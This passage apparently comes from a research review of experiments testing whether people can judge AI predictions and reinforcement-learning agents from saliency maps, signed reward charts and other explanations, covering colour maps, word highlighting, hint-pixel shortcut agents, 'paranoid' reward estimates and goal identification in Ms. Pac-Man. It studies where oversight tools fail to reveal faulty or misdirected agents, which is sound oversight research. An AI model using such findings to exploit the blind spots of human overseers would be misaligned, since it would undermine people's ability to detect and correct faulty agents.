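Participants tended to accept predictions whether or not they were correct. They accepted 69.6% of correct predictions and 66.8% of wrong ones, a difference of 2.8 percentage points. This difference equals recall plus specificity minus one (0.696 + 0.332 − 1 = 0.028). On this measure, a perfect judge scores 1, and someone whose answers are unrelated to the truth scores 0, however often they say "correct".

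There is also no sign that the average hides a skilled minority. The standard deviation of accuracy between people was 10.2 percentage points, less than the 12.5 points expected if everyone had guessed at random on 16 images.

Mean confidence was 73 per cent. If people meant this as their chance of being right, they were overconfident by almost 22 percentage points, even though 58 per cent of them described their experience with explanations of AI as intermediate or advanced.

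Labarta and colleagues report no significant difference in accuracy between the colour maps. This is weak evidence that the colours do not matter, because people who can barely do a task with any map cannot do much worse with a bad one. The published tests also compare participants with and without visual impairments within each colour map, not one map with another. Even a sound null result could hide opposite effects. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026) describes an experiment in which people looked for the odd one out among several maps. A blue scale worked best when the odd map differed in a local shape, and a rainbow scale worked best when it differed in the overall distribution of values.

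The 78 participants who reported a visual impairment, mostly colour blindness, were about as accurate as the rest, but they were less confident and reported more effort and lower efficiency. The efficiency gap was smallest with blue-white-red (effect size 0.25), larger with cividis (0.52) and largest with coolwarm (0.69). Labarta and colleagues concluded that a colour map designed for accessibility did not close the gap and may have widened it. The ranking is uncertain because some of the larger effects have weaker p-values than smaller ones, even though they list the same number of people for every map. This would make sense if far fewer people had rated cividis and coolwarm.

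The most important limitation is that nobody judged the predictions without a saliency map, so the results can't show whether the maps helped slightly, did nothing or made people's judgments worse. Labarta and colleagues also did not separate poor understanding from unfaithful explanations. Even a perfectly faithful map may not show whether a prediction is correct, so better colours were unlikely to solve that problem. The study also does not test how well people read the signs of saliency scores, because it did not ask participants whether a marked region supported or opposed the prediction.

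### Highlighted words

For language models, saliency is usually drawn by colouring words, and word length distorts how people read the colours. In Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, 50 people looked at 150 short English reviews with words highlighted in shades of red. They rated how important one word in each review had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The saliency scores were random, so a word's colour had no systematic connection with its properties.

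The strength of the colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings, as it should. But people also rated longer words as more important, up to about eight letters, perhaps because a longer word has a larger coloured box. They gave higher ratings to emotional words and lower ratings to words in long sentences, and their ratings rose as the experiment went on. Some comments show that people mixed their own view of a word's importance with its importance to the model. One participant was unsure why a full stop would matter and gave it a 3, although it was red. Others treated a very pale highlight as no highlight, a mistake that would be common in a signed display with many weak scores.

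Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment in German with 25 people and a supposed fact-checking model, and again found effects of word length, sentence length and order. With 60 other people, they used integrated gradients instead of random scores and compared three ways of drawing the scores: ordinary highlights, bars of different heights next to the words, and highlights with colours adjusted to cancel the predicted biases. The bars removed the effect of word length because every word gets the same space to show its score. The adjusted colours removed the effect of order but distorted the influence of word length in a new way. Most of the other biases remained with both the bars and the adjusted colours.

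The colouring of neighbouring words also affects how important a word seems. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, asked 100 people to rate the importance of words in Wikipedia sentences. In "New York", for example, the colour of "New" could affect the rating of "York". With random scores, a left-hand neighbour in a common phrase could pull a word's rating towards the neighbour's own level of importance. Neighbours that did not form a phrase with the word had the opposite effect, so a word seemed less important beside a strongly coloured one. With SHAP scores, the effects within phrases came from the right-hand neighbour instead. The finding that neighbours matter is therefore more secure than any rule about direction. Word length again affected ratings with both kinds of score.

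Someone reading a language-model agent's history could easily make these errors. A long file name might look more important than the word "not" in the same colour, even though "not" reverses an instruction. This is an inference, because both teams tested ordinary sentences with online workers, and Jacovi and colleagues describe their study as proof that such effects exist in one plausible setting. The experiments also used unsigned highlights. The ratings show that irrelevant properties changed how people interpreted the colours, but the experiments had no correct rating against which to measure accuracy.

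### Adding the sign

One experiment measured accuracy while changing only whether highlights showed a sign. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, asked people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by someone who had never stayed there. A simple classifier that gives every word a positive or negative weight is right about 86 per cent of the time on this task. Everyone first studied guidelines and ten worked examples. Then 80 people judged reviews without help, 80 saw the ten most important words in shades of blue, and 80 saw the same words in green for "genuine" or red for "deceptive".

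The signed highlights raised accuracy from about 60 to about 70 per cent. Unsigned highlights did not significantly change accuracy compared with no help, and the difference between signed and unsigned highlights was highly significant. This is good evidence that the sign provided the useful information, at least for people who had completed a tutorial.

The colours of the signed highlights nearly reveal the classifier's answer, because the classifier probably labels a review full of red words as deceptive. People may therefore have improved by following the classifier. Consistent with this, showing them its prediction as well brought no significant further gain. If this explanation is right, the same display would help an overseer much less in spotting the classifier's mistakes. Even with the signed highlights, people remained far less accurate than the classifier, though 8 per cent of participants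 in the groups that had them, alone or with further help, beat it on the reviews they judged. Lai and colleagues also used a question to check that participants could tell red from green, so the result does not cover people who cannot.

In *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked more directly whether people understand signed scores. They explained predicted house prices with three charts of SHAP values. In a bar chart, every feature has a bar to the left or right of a shared zero. A waterfall plot lays the bars end to end, from the average prediction to the final one. A force plot puts all positive contributions on one side of the prediction and all negative ones on the other, somewhat like a split display. In the first experiment, each of 267 people used two of the charts and answered nine questions about each.

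Participants did worst overall with the force plot, and about equally well with the bar chart and the waterfall plot. The type of question made a bigger difference than the type of plot. According to the fitted model, a typical participant with a bar chart answered about 87 per cent of the basic questions correctly, such as whether a feature was among the three most important, but only about 44 per cent of the questions about positive and negative effects. On the latter, participants did no worse with the force plot than with the bar chart.

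Part of this drop came from a misunderstanding that a better chart might not fix. Two of the four questions about sign were about what would happen to the predicted price if a feature increased. SHAP values cannot show this, because their signs, like those of integrated gradients, only compare the feature with a baseline. Yet 91 per cent of participants expected the price to rise or fall. Collaris and colleagues suspect that many relied on common sense, such as the idea that more crime lowers house prices, instead of reading the chart.

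They then tried to correct some odd features of the standard designs and tested the new versions on 279 new participants. SHAP's charts use red for positive and blue for negative, the force plot puts positive contributions on the left, and the waterfall plot reads from bottom to top. The changes did not notably improve accuracy. In the combined data, people who reported knowing more about AI found the charts more informative but gave slightly fewer correct answers.

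## Experiments in which people predict or compare agents with saliency maps

People who judge an agent with a saliency map have to infer how it behaves over time from pictures of single moments. A house-price chart explains one prediction, but an agent chooses between several actions, and the scene changes after every choice. The most direct test of signed displays would be to show the same agent to different groups, each with a split display, a diverging map or an unsigned map, and compare how accurately they judge it. A limited search found no such experiment.

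Most controlled studies of people judging agents with saliency maps date from 2018 to 2021 and used agents that play simple games. Their maps were unsigned or positive-only, or had shading whose meaning was unclear, so the studies mainly test whether people judge an agent better with a map than without one. One of the studies also included a signed chart of expected rewards.

### Choosing the more robust agent

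In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) tested whether people could spot an agent with a planted fault. They added "hint pixels" to the top of each Breakout frame. The brightness of these pixels showed which move an expert agent would probably make. One agent learned to imitate the expert with these hints. A control agent learned in the same way but with random hint pixels, so it had to rely on the game itself. Both scored at or above human baselines, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play.

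To make the saliency maps, the researchers blurred one small patch of the frame at a time and measured how much the network's outputs changed. For the value estimate V, the saliency of a patch is

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(V(I) - V(I')\big)^2$$

where I is the original sequence of frames and I′ is the same sequence with the patch blurred in the latest frame. Squaring removes the sign, so these maps are unsigned. The paper usually draws the policy map in blue and the value map in red, so a viewer who knows the common red-and-blue convention could mistake two outputs for two signs.

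In the survey, 31 students watched videos of both agents playing without maps and answered questions about the agents. Then they watched the same videos with maps and answered again. The table shows which agent they thought had the more robust strategy.

| | Control agent (correct) | Agent with useful hints | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 35.5% | 48.4% | 16.1% |
| Video with maps | 58.1% | 25.8% | 16.1% |

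The students gave a net seven more correct answers with the maps than without them. Without maps, 67.7 per cent said the faulty agent's main source of information was the ball, and with maps the same share said it was the hint pixels. No comparison group watched the videos twice without maps, so some of the improvement could come from a second viewing. But a second viewing alone is unlikely to have led two thirds of the students to name a row of pixels that most had ignored the first time.

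The hint-pixel experiment is a favourable case because the hint pixels are not part of the game. Any colour on them is suspicious, so the viewer doesn't need to know its sign or how the agent uses the pixels. In CoinRun, the coin and the end wall both belong in the level and appear together, so colour on either looks sensible. The students in the hint-pixel experiment could also compare the faulty agent with a sound one, which an overseer usually can't do. Even so, 13 of the 31 students did not pick the control agent when they had the maps.

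### Choosing the better player

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, set a harder task, since no single spot on the screen revealed the answer. They trained three agents to play the Atari version of Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward. One earned the normal score, one earned rewards only for power pills, and one earned the normal score but lost points when a ghost caught it. The 133 participants, recruited online, watched video summaries of two agents at a time and chose the one they would want to play for them. They received a small bonus for choosing the agent with the higher average score.

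Each summary showed five moments from the agent's play, with a little of what happened before and after. Half of the groups saw a random sample of moments. The other half saw important moments, meaning those with a large gap between the agent's estimates for its best and second-best actions. For example, a choice between actions estimated at 10 and 4 matters much more than one between actions estimated at 10 and 9.9. The program also skipped moments that closely resembled ones already in the summary.

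In each half, one group also saw green saliency maps over the frames. The calculation included only positive contributions, so no colour showed evidence against an action.

Participants also watched each agent separately and chose up to three objects that seemed most important to its strategy. They gained points for objects that matched the researchers' predetermined answers and lost points for others. The table gives the average total score over the three agents.

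| Moments in the summary | Saliency maps | Correct choice of better agent | Object score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 54% | 1.50 |
| Random | Yes | 65% | 0.73 |
| Important | No | 70% | 2.50 |
| Important | Yes | 71% | 2.55 |

Guessing in the comparison task would give 50 per cent accuracy. Without saliency maps, showing important moments instead of random ones improved accuracy significantly (p = 0.014). Adding maps to random moments may have helped (p = 0.062), but adding them to important moments made almost no difference. With only about 33 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

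With random moments, people who saw maps had object scores half as high as those of people who did not, and the paper does not discuss this possible harm. The published averages and margins of error suggest that the reported p-value of 0.965 comes from a one-sided test for improvement. If so, the high value does not indicate that the maps had no effect, and a one-sided test for harm would give about 0.035. This is only weak evidence that the maps misled people, because it is one comparison among several and the researchers' answers may not match what the agents really used.

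In their written descriptions of the agents' strategies, participants with maps more often noted that the agents relied mostly on the area around Pac-Man. Among people who saw important moments, the average score for these descriptions was 2.13 with maps and 1.50 without, though this difference was not significant either (p = 0.088). The choice of moments helped people identify the agents' goals more than the maps did.

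The maps probably helped so little for several reasons. Fewer than one in three explanations of the object choices mentioned the green highlighting, and even fewer did in the comparison task. Some people in the pilot studies thought an agent was good when its saliency covered many areas because it seemed to consider more information, when it actually hadn't yet learned which information was important. Huber and colleagues also replaced trained weights with random ones and found that the maps depended too little on the last layers, where the network distinguishes between actions. Such a map can show roughly where the network gets its information, but not why the agent went left instead of right.

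Participants who had taken a course in AI or done research on it seemed to benefit more from saliency maps. In the comparison task, those who saw important moments averaged 2.5 correct choices out of 3 with maps and 1.6 without. These groups had four and five people, so the results only justify running a larger study.

### Predicting Pac-Man's next move

Object saliency maps assign a value to each whole object and give that value a sign. Li, Sycara and Iyer (2018), in *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, cover an object with the background colour and measure how this changes the estimated reward Q for the agent's chosen action a:

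$$w = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a)$$

Here, s is the original frame and s_o is the frame without the object. If the estimate for moving right is 5.0 with a pellet in view and 4.6 without it, the pellet has a value of +0.4, and Li and colleagues call it a "good" object. If removing a ghost raises the estimate from 5.0 to 5.4, the ghost has a value of −0.4 and is a "bad" object.

In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) showed 40 people maps of this kind in shades of grey. It is unclear whether light and dark represented the sign. The paper describes the shading in one place as the relative importance of objects and in another as their valence, meaning positive or negative influence, and it gives no key. A pellet at +0.4 and a ghost at −0.4 would have the same shade on a map of importance but opposite shades on a map of valence.

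Participants first watched five-second clips of the game and judged whether three frames of a saliency map came from the same clip. They were right 61.0 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing, and improved from 56.5 per cent in the first half of the trials to 65.5 per cent in the second. Iyer and colleagues also report a score of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance, but this score pools all 40 people's answers to each question, so it is little guide to how well one person could do the task.

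In the prediction task, all participants watched clips that stopped just before an important move. Half then saw three screenshots, and the other half saw the corresponding saliency maps. The screenshot group predicted 56.5 per cent of the moves correctly and the map group 58.0 per cent. With 20 people in each group and ten moves per person, the difference is about three answers out of 200.

The map group lacked some information, since the maps showed neither the walls of the maze nor what each object was. Equal accuracy may therefore mean that the maps contained other useful information that made up for this. The experiment cannot show how much the maps would have helped people who also saw the screenshots, as an overseer normally would.

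The results also varied widely between the ten moves. The screenshot group did better on one and the map group on two. In one of those two, Pac-Man could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some pellets. Three quarters of the screenshot group predicted left, and nearly all of them mentioned the cherry. In the map group, 60 per cent correctly predicted down, citing the dark elements below. The map seems to have kept some participants from guessing based on how a person would play.

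This example is also the best evidence of how people read the shading. They took dark objects as attractive or important, which fits the dark-is-more bias found with ordinary charts. The example does not show whether they could recognise a bad object, because pellets are good for Pac-Man and may also have had large values. If a dark ghost had been below, the same reading could have led them to predict a move towards it.

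### Finding the engine's move in chess

A saliency map can highlight an object that has no bearing on an agent's choice because it affects every action equally. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) introduced SARFA, a method designed to leave such objects out. Suppose a chess engine gives its best move a value of 5 and two others a value of 4, and removing the queen lowers all three by 3. Iyer's method gives the queen a saliency of 3, although the differences between the moves' values have not changed.

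SARFA first converts the values into shares with the softmax function and measures how much the share of the chosen move falls when a piece is removed. This drop, Δp, is zero for the queen in the example. The method then calculates a number K, which is 1 if the relative values of the other moves stay the same and approaches 0 as they change. The saliency is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

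With Δp = 0.4, a piece has a saliency of 0.57 if K is 1, but only 0.31 if K is 0.25. Saliency ranges from 0 to 1, so no value can show that a piece counts against the chosen move.

In one experiment, 40 fairly strong chess players received 15 puzzles, each with either no saliency map or a map from one of three methods.

| Map | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
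| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| Greydanus's method | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
| Iyer's method | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

Accuracy was 16 percentage points higher with SARFA's maps than with no map, and 32 points lower with Iyer's maps than with no map. Puri and colleagues describe Iyer's maps as marginally better than no map, which contradicts their results. They also say that Greydanus's maps often confused players by highlighting pieces unrelated to the tactic.

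These results also support the theoretical warning that a value map can be a poor guide to an agent's move. But the puzzles did not test whether players understood the engine. SARFA's map explains a particular move, and in a puzzle the engine's move is normally the solution, so a good map reveals part of the solution. Such a map could likewise help an overseer predict an action that the agent has already chosen, but would not necessarily help them predict what it will do in a new situation.

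### Saliency maps and signed reward bars

The most detailed of these studies tested saliency maps and a signed chart, separately and together. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reported it briefly, and *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) reported it in full. The 124 participants were from a university and had never taken a course in AI. They studied an agent that controlled a tank in a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decision points, the tank had to attack one of the objects on a map with four quadrants. The agent gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its friends.

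The signed chart shows what the agent expects to gain or lose from each action. Each action has six bars, one per kind of reward, such as damage to enemy forts or damage to friendly forts. The six values, which can be positive or negative, add up to the agent's overall estimate for that action. The researchers trained a separate network to estimate each kind of reward.

The saliency maps were unsigned. The researchers changed one property of an object at a time, for example by turning a friend into an enemy, and recorded the absolute change in the estimate. Brighter colours meant larger changes. The researchers told participants that the maps were "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall", which may have encouraged them to think of saliency as attention.

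One group saw only the game, and the other three also saw saliency maps, reward bars, or both. At the end, everyone described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions. People who saw both displays scored significantly higher than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). When the researchers compared everyone who had seen a given display with everyone who had not, the benefit was significant for the bars (p = 0.012) but not for the maps (p = 0.086).

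The descriptions also show which features of the agent participants noticed with each display. About half of the participants saw the bars, and about half saw the maps.

| What people noticed | Number of people | How many had seen the relevant display |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to maximise its score | 46 | 36 had seen bars |
| It takes future rewards into account | 13 | 9 had seen bars |
| It expects penalties that will not occur | 8 | 8 had seen bars |
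| It acts differently when close to destruction | 15 | 10 had seen maps |

The first and third rows are good evidence that the bars helped. If the display had made no difference, there would have been only about a 0.4 per cent chance that all eight people in the third row came from the groups with bars. The evidence that maps helped people notice the change near destruction is much weaker, because chance alone would produce a split of ten to five or better about 15 per cent of the time.

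The eight people in the third row found a real fault, which Anderson and colleagues call paranoia. The agent's estimates included large losses from damaging its friends, even for actions that attacked enemies. During training, the agent sometimes made random moves to explore the game, including attacks on friends, so its estimates included losses from future accidents of this kind. The random moves stopped after training, but the estimates stayed the same. The bars showed the exaggerated losses directly, yet only eight of the roughly 62 people who saw them mentioned the problem.

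This result supports showing signs to an overseer, but it is not evidence for a split saliency display, because the bars divide the agent's estimate by kind of reward and a saliency map divides it by parts of the input. Signed maps might not have exposed the fault. If the baseline estimate already included the exaggerated losses, the map would not mark any object as their cause.

### How the same people predicted the agent's moves

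Better descriptions did not reliably lead to better predictions. Participants predicted each attack before they saw the explanation for it, so a display could help only if they learned something from it that applied to later decisions. The saliency group was the most accurate at five of the 14 decisions, and one of the two groups with bars was at another five. At three decisions, the group with neither display did best and the group with both did worst. No group clearly improved over the session.

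The bars were most useful for correcting many people's false expectation that the agent would attack an enemy tank to save a friendly city. The agent ignored tanks unless there was no other enemy, and none of the six kinds of reward covered damage to enemy tanks. At one of these decisions, only 19 people predicted the attack correctly, and 68 per cent of them had seen the bars.

People who were shown bars often tried to predict the next chart and then chose the action they expected to have the tallest bars. The group shown only bars also referred to the current state of the game significantly less often than the other groups. This could be a problem in oversight, because an overseer who concentrates on the explanation may miss a change in the situation.

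The maps may have corrected a different mistake, ignoring the agent's own health. At one decision where health seems to have mattered, everyone who had seen only the bars was wrong. A few people with both displays were right and explained their choice with information from both. But the group with both displays did no better overall than the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

Using both displays took a lot of effort. People with bars reported significantly higher mental demand than people with maps alone. At every decision, showing both displays added more time than the sum of what each display added alone. The group with both displays also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. The number of maps may explain part of the burden, since people with both displays could see four rows of maps and the saliency group only one. The experiment therefore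 cannot separate the difficulty of combining two displays from the difficulty of reading more maps.

### What changed in 2025

By 2025, researchers were getting larger effects from other kinds of explanation than from saliency maps. Saliency maps of agents were still used mainly by researchers. Beylier and colleagues point out that these researchers typically made maps for a single agent in a few situations and interpreted them by eye.

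In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) asked 70 people to work out why an agent had failed to make coffee in a game-like kitchen with fictional recipes. In each of four scenarios, the researchers had moved, blocked or removed an object after training the agent. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots of the failure. One group also saw generated pictures of what the world should have looked like for the agent to take the right action. Participants then chose one of four objects and one of four things that could have happened to it, so a random answer had a 1 in 16 chance of being correct.

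The group with the generated pictures found the cause in 64.86 per cent of cases, and the other group in 26.52 per cent. Both groups took about the same time, but the group with the pictures reported less mental effort. The benefit varied with the type of fault. When an essential object had moved, the pictures raised accuracy from 33.33 to 86.49 per cent. When a non-essential object was missing, they raised it from 3.03 to only 27.03 per cent.

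Unlike a saliency map, the pictures can show something absent from the real scene, such as a missing microwave. The test favoured the pictures, however, much as the hint pixels favoured saliency maps. Singh and colleagues deliberately trained each agent in one unchanging kitchen, so the pictures of what it expected closely resembled the kitchen before the change, and people could find the fault by comparing two images. The group with pictures also reported more trust in the system, although the agent had failed in all four scenarios.

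*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) also supports the finding that the choice of scenes matters. People watched demonstrations and judged whether a new version of an agent was better than the old one. When an update had made the agent worse, 72.7 per cent of judgments about its general performance were correct with scenes chosen for contrast, compared with 42.0 per cent when both versions appeared in the same setting. But when an update had improved the agent, people judged its performance in a particular setting more accurately after seeing both versions in that setting (89.8 per cent correct) than after seeing the scenes chosen for contrast (77.7 per cent). An overseer who mainly wants to reject harmful updates should therefore see different scenes from one who wants to confirm a particular improvement.

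## Experiments in which people identify an agent's goal

An overseer can predict most of an agent's moves and still be wrong about its goal, as an auditor of the CoinRun agents could easily have been. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether people can work out a goal from an explanation. It compared an unsigned saliency map with three other kinds of explanation, and people did worst with the map.

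### Four agents and four kinds of explanation

The researchers trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward.

| Goal | Reward |
|---|---|
| Eat dots | +1 for each dot |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | +1 for each energy pill, and for each ghost eaten while a pill has turned it blue |
| Survive | +0.5 for each time step alive |
| Lose a life | −0.5 for each time step alive |

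The researchers included the goal of losing a life, which no sensible player would pursue, because someone debugging an agent has to recognise strange behaviour as well as ordinary behaviour.

The 100 participants, recruited online, saw one frame of the game at a time, with an explanation of one agent's decision in that frame. They chose the agent's goal from the four options and rated their confidence. Each person answered four questions with each kind of explanation, for a total of 1,600 answers. Every frame appeared about equally often with each of the four agents, so someone who looked only at the frame would be right 25 per cent of the time.

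One kind of explanation was a video of the same agent in a similar past situation. Another was a chart of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 time steps, with a summary written by a language model. A third stated the agent's next action in words, an idea from Gyevnar and Towers's *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The last was a saliency map for the next action.

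| Explanation | Correct answers | Answers given with confidence | Correct among confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar training videos | 53.0% | 68% | 57% |
| Forecast rewards | 34.9% | 45% | 37% |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 55% | 28% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% |

"With confidence" means that people chose "confident" or "very confident" on a five-point scale.

The videos probably worked best because they show the agent pursuing its goal, so people have less to infer. Even so, people who watched the dot-eating agent named energy pills and ghosts as its goal slightly more often (46 answers) than dots (41 answers).

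### How the saliency map was computed

The maps came from SARFA, the method that Puri and colleagues tested on chess puzzles. It combines Δp, the drop in the chosen move's share when part of the frame is disturbed, with K, which falls as the other moves change relative to one another. To find K, the method converts the values of those other moves into shares and measures how far the shares shift. The measure of the shift, D, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when nothing changes:

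$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D}$$

Suppose an agent values left at 2, right at 1 and up at 1, so it goes left. The softmax function gives left a probability of 0.576. If blurring a ghost on the right raises the value of right to 2, the probability of left falls to 0.422, so Δp is 0.154. Right and up split the remaining probability equally before the blur and 0.73 to 0.27 after it, so D is 0.11 and K is 0.90. The harmonic mean of Δp and K is 0.26, so the ghost is moderately bright on the map.

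If the ghost is on the left instead, and blurring it raises the value of left from 2 to 3, then the ghost counted against the move the agent chose. The share of left rises to 0.787 without the ghost, so Δp is −0.211 and the formula gives −0.53. But SARFA's scale starts at 0, so its maps are unsigned and cannot show such a ghost.

The maps also explain only one move, and agents with different goals often make the same move. Such agents shared a best action in nine of the 20 frames, according to *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025), a doctoral thesis that reports the same experiment in more detail. Even when the moves differ, the maps can look alike. A ghost would be equally bright for an agent that runs away from it and for one that runs towards it to lose a life.

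### Why the most common answer was wrong

With the saliency map, the most common answer was wrong for all four agents. The counts are from the thesis, with the correct answers in bold here.

| Agent's real goal | People said: dots | Pills and ghosts | Survive | Lose a life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat dots | **27** | 30 | 22 | 23 |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | 25 | **21** | 33 | 20 |
| Survive | 23 | 33 | **27** | 16 |
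| Lose a life | 37 | 22 | 25 | **16** |

Towers and colleagues suggest that people and networks disagree about which features matter for a goal. People who expect a dot-eating agent to rely on dots will name the wrong goal if the network of an agent with a different goal relies on the same part of the maze. Some people may also have misunderstood the heat maps. One participant complained that they showed "just an average of all movement", although SARFA does not record movement.

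The mismatch is plausible, but chance could have produced much the same table. If everyone guessed at random, the correct answer would be the most common one for none of the four agents about a third of the time (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32). The 91 correct answers out of 400 are also not statistically different from the 100 expected from guessing. A standard test of the whole table finds no clear evidence that people's answers depended on the agent's goal (p ≈ 0.2). The results therefore better support the claim that these maps gave people almost no information about the goal than the claim that they steered people towards particular wrong goals. The best evidence for the second claim is the agent that tried to lose a life, which 37 people thought was trying to eat dots and only 16 identified correctly.

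### Confidence without accuracy

People were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers with the saliency map, but only 45 of those 188 (24 per cent) were right. Guessing among the four options would do about as well, so people were overconfident. The size of the overconfidence can't be calculated, because they rated their confidence in words rather than percentages. People who oversee coding agents can be overconfident too.

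Confidence predicted accuracy better with the videos, where accuracy rose from 31 per cent for "unconfident" answers to 60 per cent for "very confident" ones. With the next action in words, only 21 per cent of "very confident" answers were right. Across the 100 participants, average confidence had a correlation of 0.159 with accuracy, so it accounted for less than 3 per cent of the variation in accuracy between people.

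Ratings of the explanations were also a poor guide to accuracy. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated their understanding at 3.56 with the videos and 3.50 with the next action in words, although they were almost twice as accurate with the videos. They gave forecast rewards the lowest rating (3.01), below even the saliency map (3.23), but their accuracy with forecast rewards was second best. This supports Gyevnar and Towers's argument that such ratings measure people's opinions of an explanation and not how well it works.

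### The goal that a sign revealed

Forecast rewards helped with only one goal. People were right 50.5 per cent of the time about the agent that tried to lose a life, but their accuracy was close to chance for the other three. Towers and colleagues attribute this to the sign of the rewards, because this agent was the only one with negative rewards.

The counts in the thesis support them. People answered "lose a life" 75 times with forecast rewards and 75 times with the saliency map, but they were right 51 times with the forecasts and 16 times with the map. The difference therefore can't be explained by people choosing that answer more often. This check matters because people can score highly on one goal by favouring that answer. For example, when the next action was described in words, people recognised the surviving agent about 46 per cent of the time, but they chose "survive" so often (144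 times) that only a third of those answers were correct.

The sign helped people only to tell positive rewards from negative ones. When one of the three agents with positive rewards was on the screen and people chose one of those three goals, they were right in 89 of 275 answers, or 32 per cent, compared with 33 per cent expected from guessing. The charts contained information about the goal, since dots bring a reward every two or three time steps and pills or ghosts only every 20 to 30, but people did not use it successfully. Even for the agent with negative rewards, about half of the answers were wrong.

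Some participants may have learned the sign from the written summaries instead of the chart. Towers describes several sets of instructions for the language model that wrote the summaries, and one set requires the model to mention whether the rewards are positive or negative. A sentence that mentions negative rewards is much easier to understand than bars below a line.

### A sign on a reward and a sign on a pixel

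The forecasts come from a method in Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*. An agent's estimate for an action a in a situation s is a sum of expected rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{i}\, \mathbb{E}[R_{t+i}]$$

Here R is the reward at each future time step, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. An ordinary network outputs only the total. The modified network outputs the first N terms separately, plus the sum of all later terms. In one example, a drone's estimates for two routes look almost the same, at 3.26 and 3.52. The separate terms show that one route leads to a single large reward at the end, and the other to four small ones that start sooner.

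The sign of a forecast reward shows whether the agent expects to gain or lose points at that moment. The sign of a pixel on a saliency map shows whether that part of the frame raises or lowers an output, compared with a baseline. These signs can be opposite. Suppose there is no discounting and a nearby ghost shortens the time an agent expects to stay alive from 20 steps to 8.

| Agent | Each forecast reward | Value without the ghost | Value with the ghost | Ghost's attribution |
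|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survive | +0.5 | +10 | +4 | −6 |
| Lose a life | −0.5 | −10 | −4 | +6 |

For the agent whose goal is to lose a life, every forecast reward is negative, but the ghost's contribution to the value estimate is positive because it ends the losses sooner. A split display of the value estimate would therefore show the ghost in the positive panel. An overseer who knew how to read the panel would have a strong clue that something was wrong with the agent's goal. But an overseer might dismiss the unexpected positive sign, as researchers did when buzzsaws seemed to raise the value in CoinRun.

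A signed map of the chosen action would not provide the same clue. The ghost makes one agent more likely to run away and the other more likely to approach, so its sign could be positive for both. Towers and colleagues tested neither kind of signed map, so their experiment does not show whether people could use one to identify a goal.

The sign of a reward is also an unreliable clue to the goal, because it depends on how the designers wrote the reward. They could have trained the surviving agent with only a penalty of −1 for dying. Its goal would have been much the same, but its forecast rewards would all have been zero or negative, and people who relied on the sign would probably have said that it wanted to lose a life. Similarly, the signed reward bars in the strategy game showed penalties that the agent expected but would never receive, and these were little help in identifying its goal.

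### How much the low scores prove

Each person answered only four questions with each kind of explanation, so individual scores are very uncertain. Participants could continue after getting one of the two introductory comprehension questions wrong, and there were no attention checks later. Most people spent between three and six minutes on all 16 goal questions. Those who took longer tended to do better (a correlation of 0.325), so some of the low scores probably reflect haste. But haste doesn't explain why the saliency map came last, because the same people were right more than half of the time with the videos.

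The agents also made mistakes. If an agent that is meant to survive moves towards a ghost by mistake, a correct explanation of that move will suggest the wrong goal. This probably hurts explanations of a single move most, since a video gives the agent time to recover. Some images were very small on participants' screens, and several participants found the explanations confusing, so better instructions might raise the scores for the saliency map and the forecasts. Previous experience of AI seems unlikely to help much, since the 39 people who had it averaged 33.0 per cent over all four explanations and the rest averaged 36.2 per cent.

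### Asking which reward matters more

People did better when the explanation split the agent's estimated reward by type. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained agents to drive on a highway or play Ms. Pac-Man. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping to the right-hand lane. Participants saw either random or important moments of play, with or without reward bars like those in the strategy game. They judged which of two rewards each agent prioritized, or whether it had no preference.

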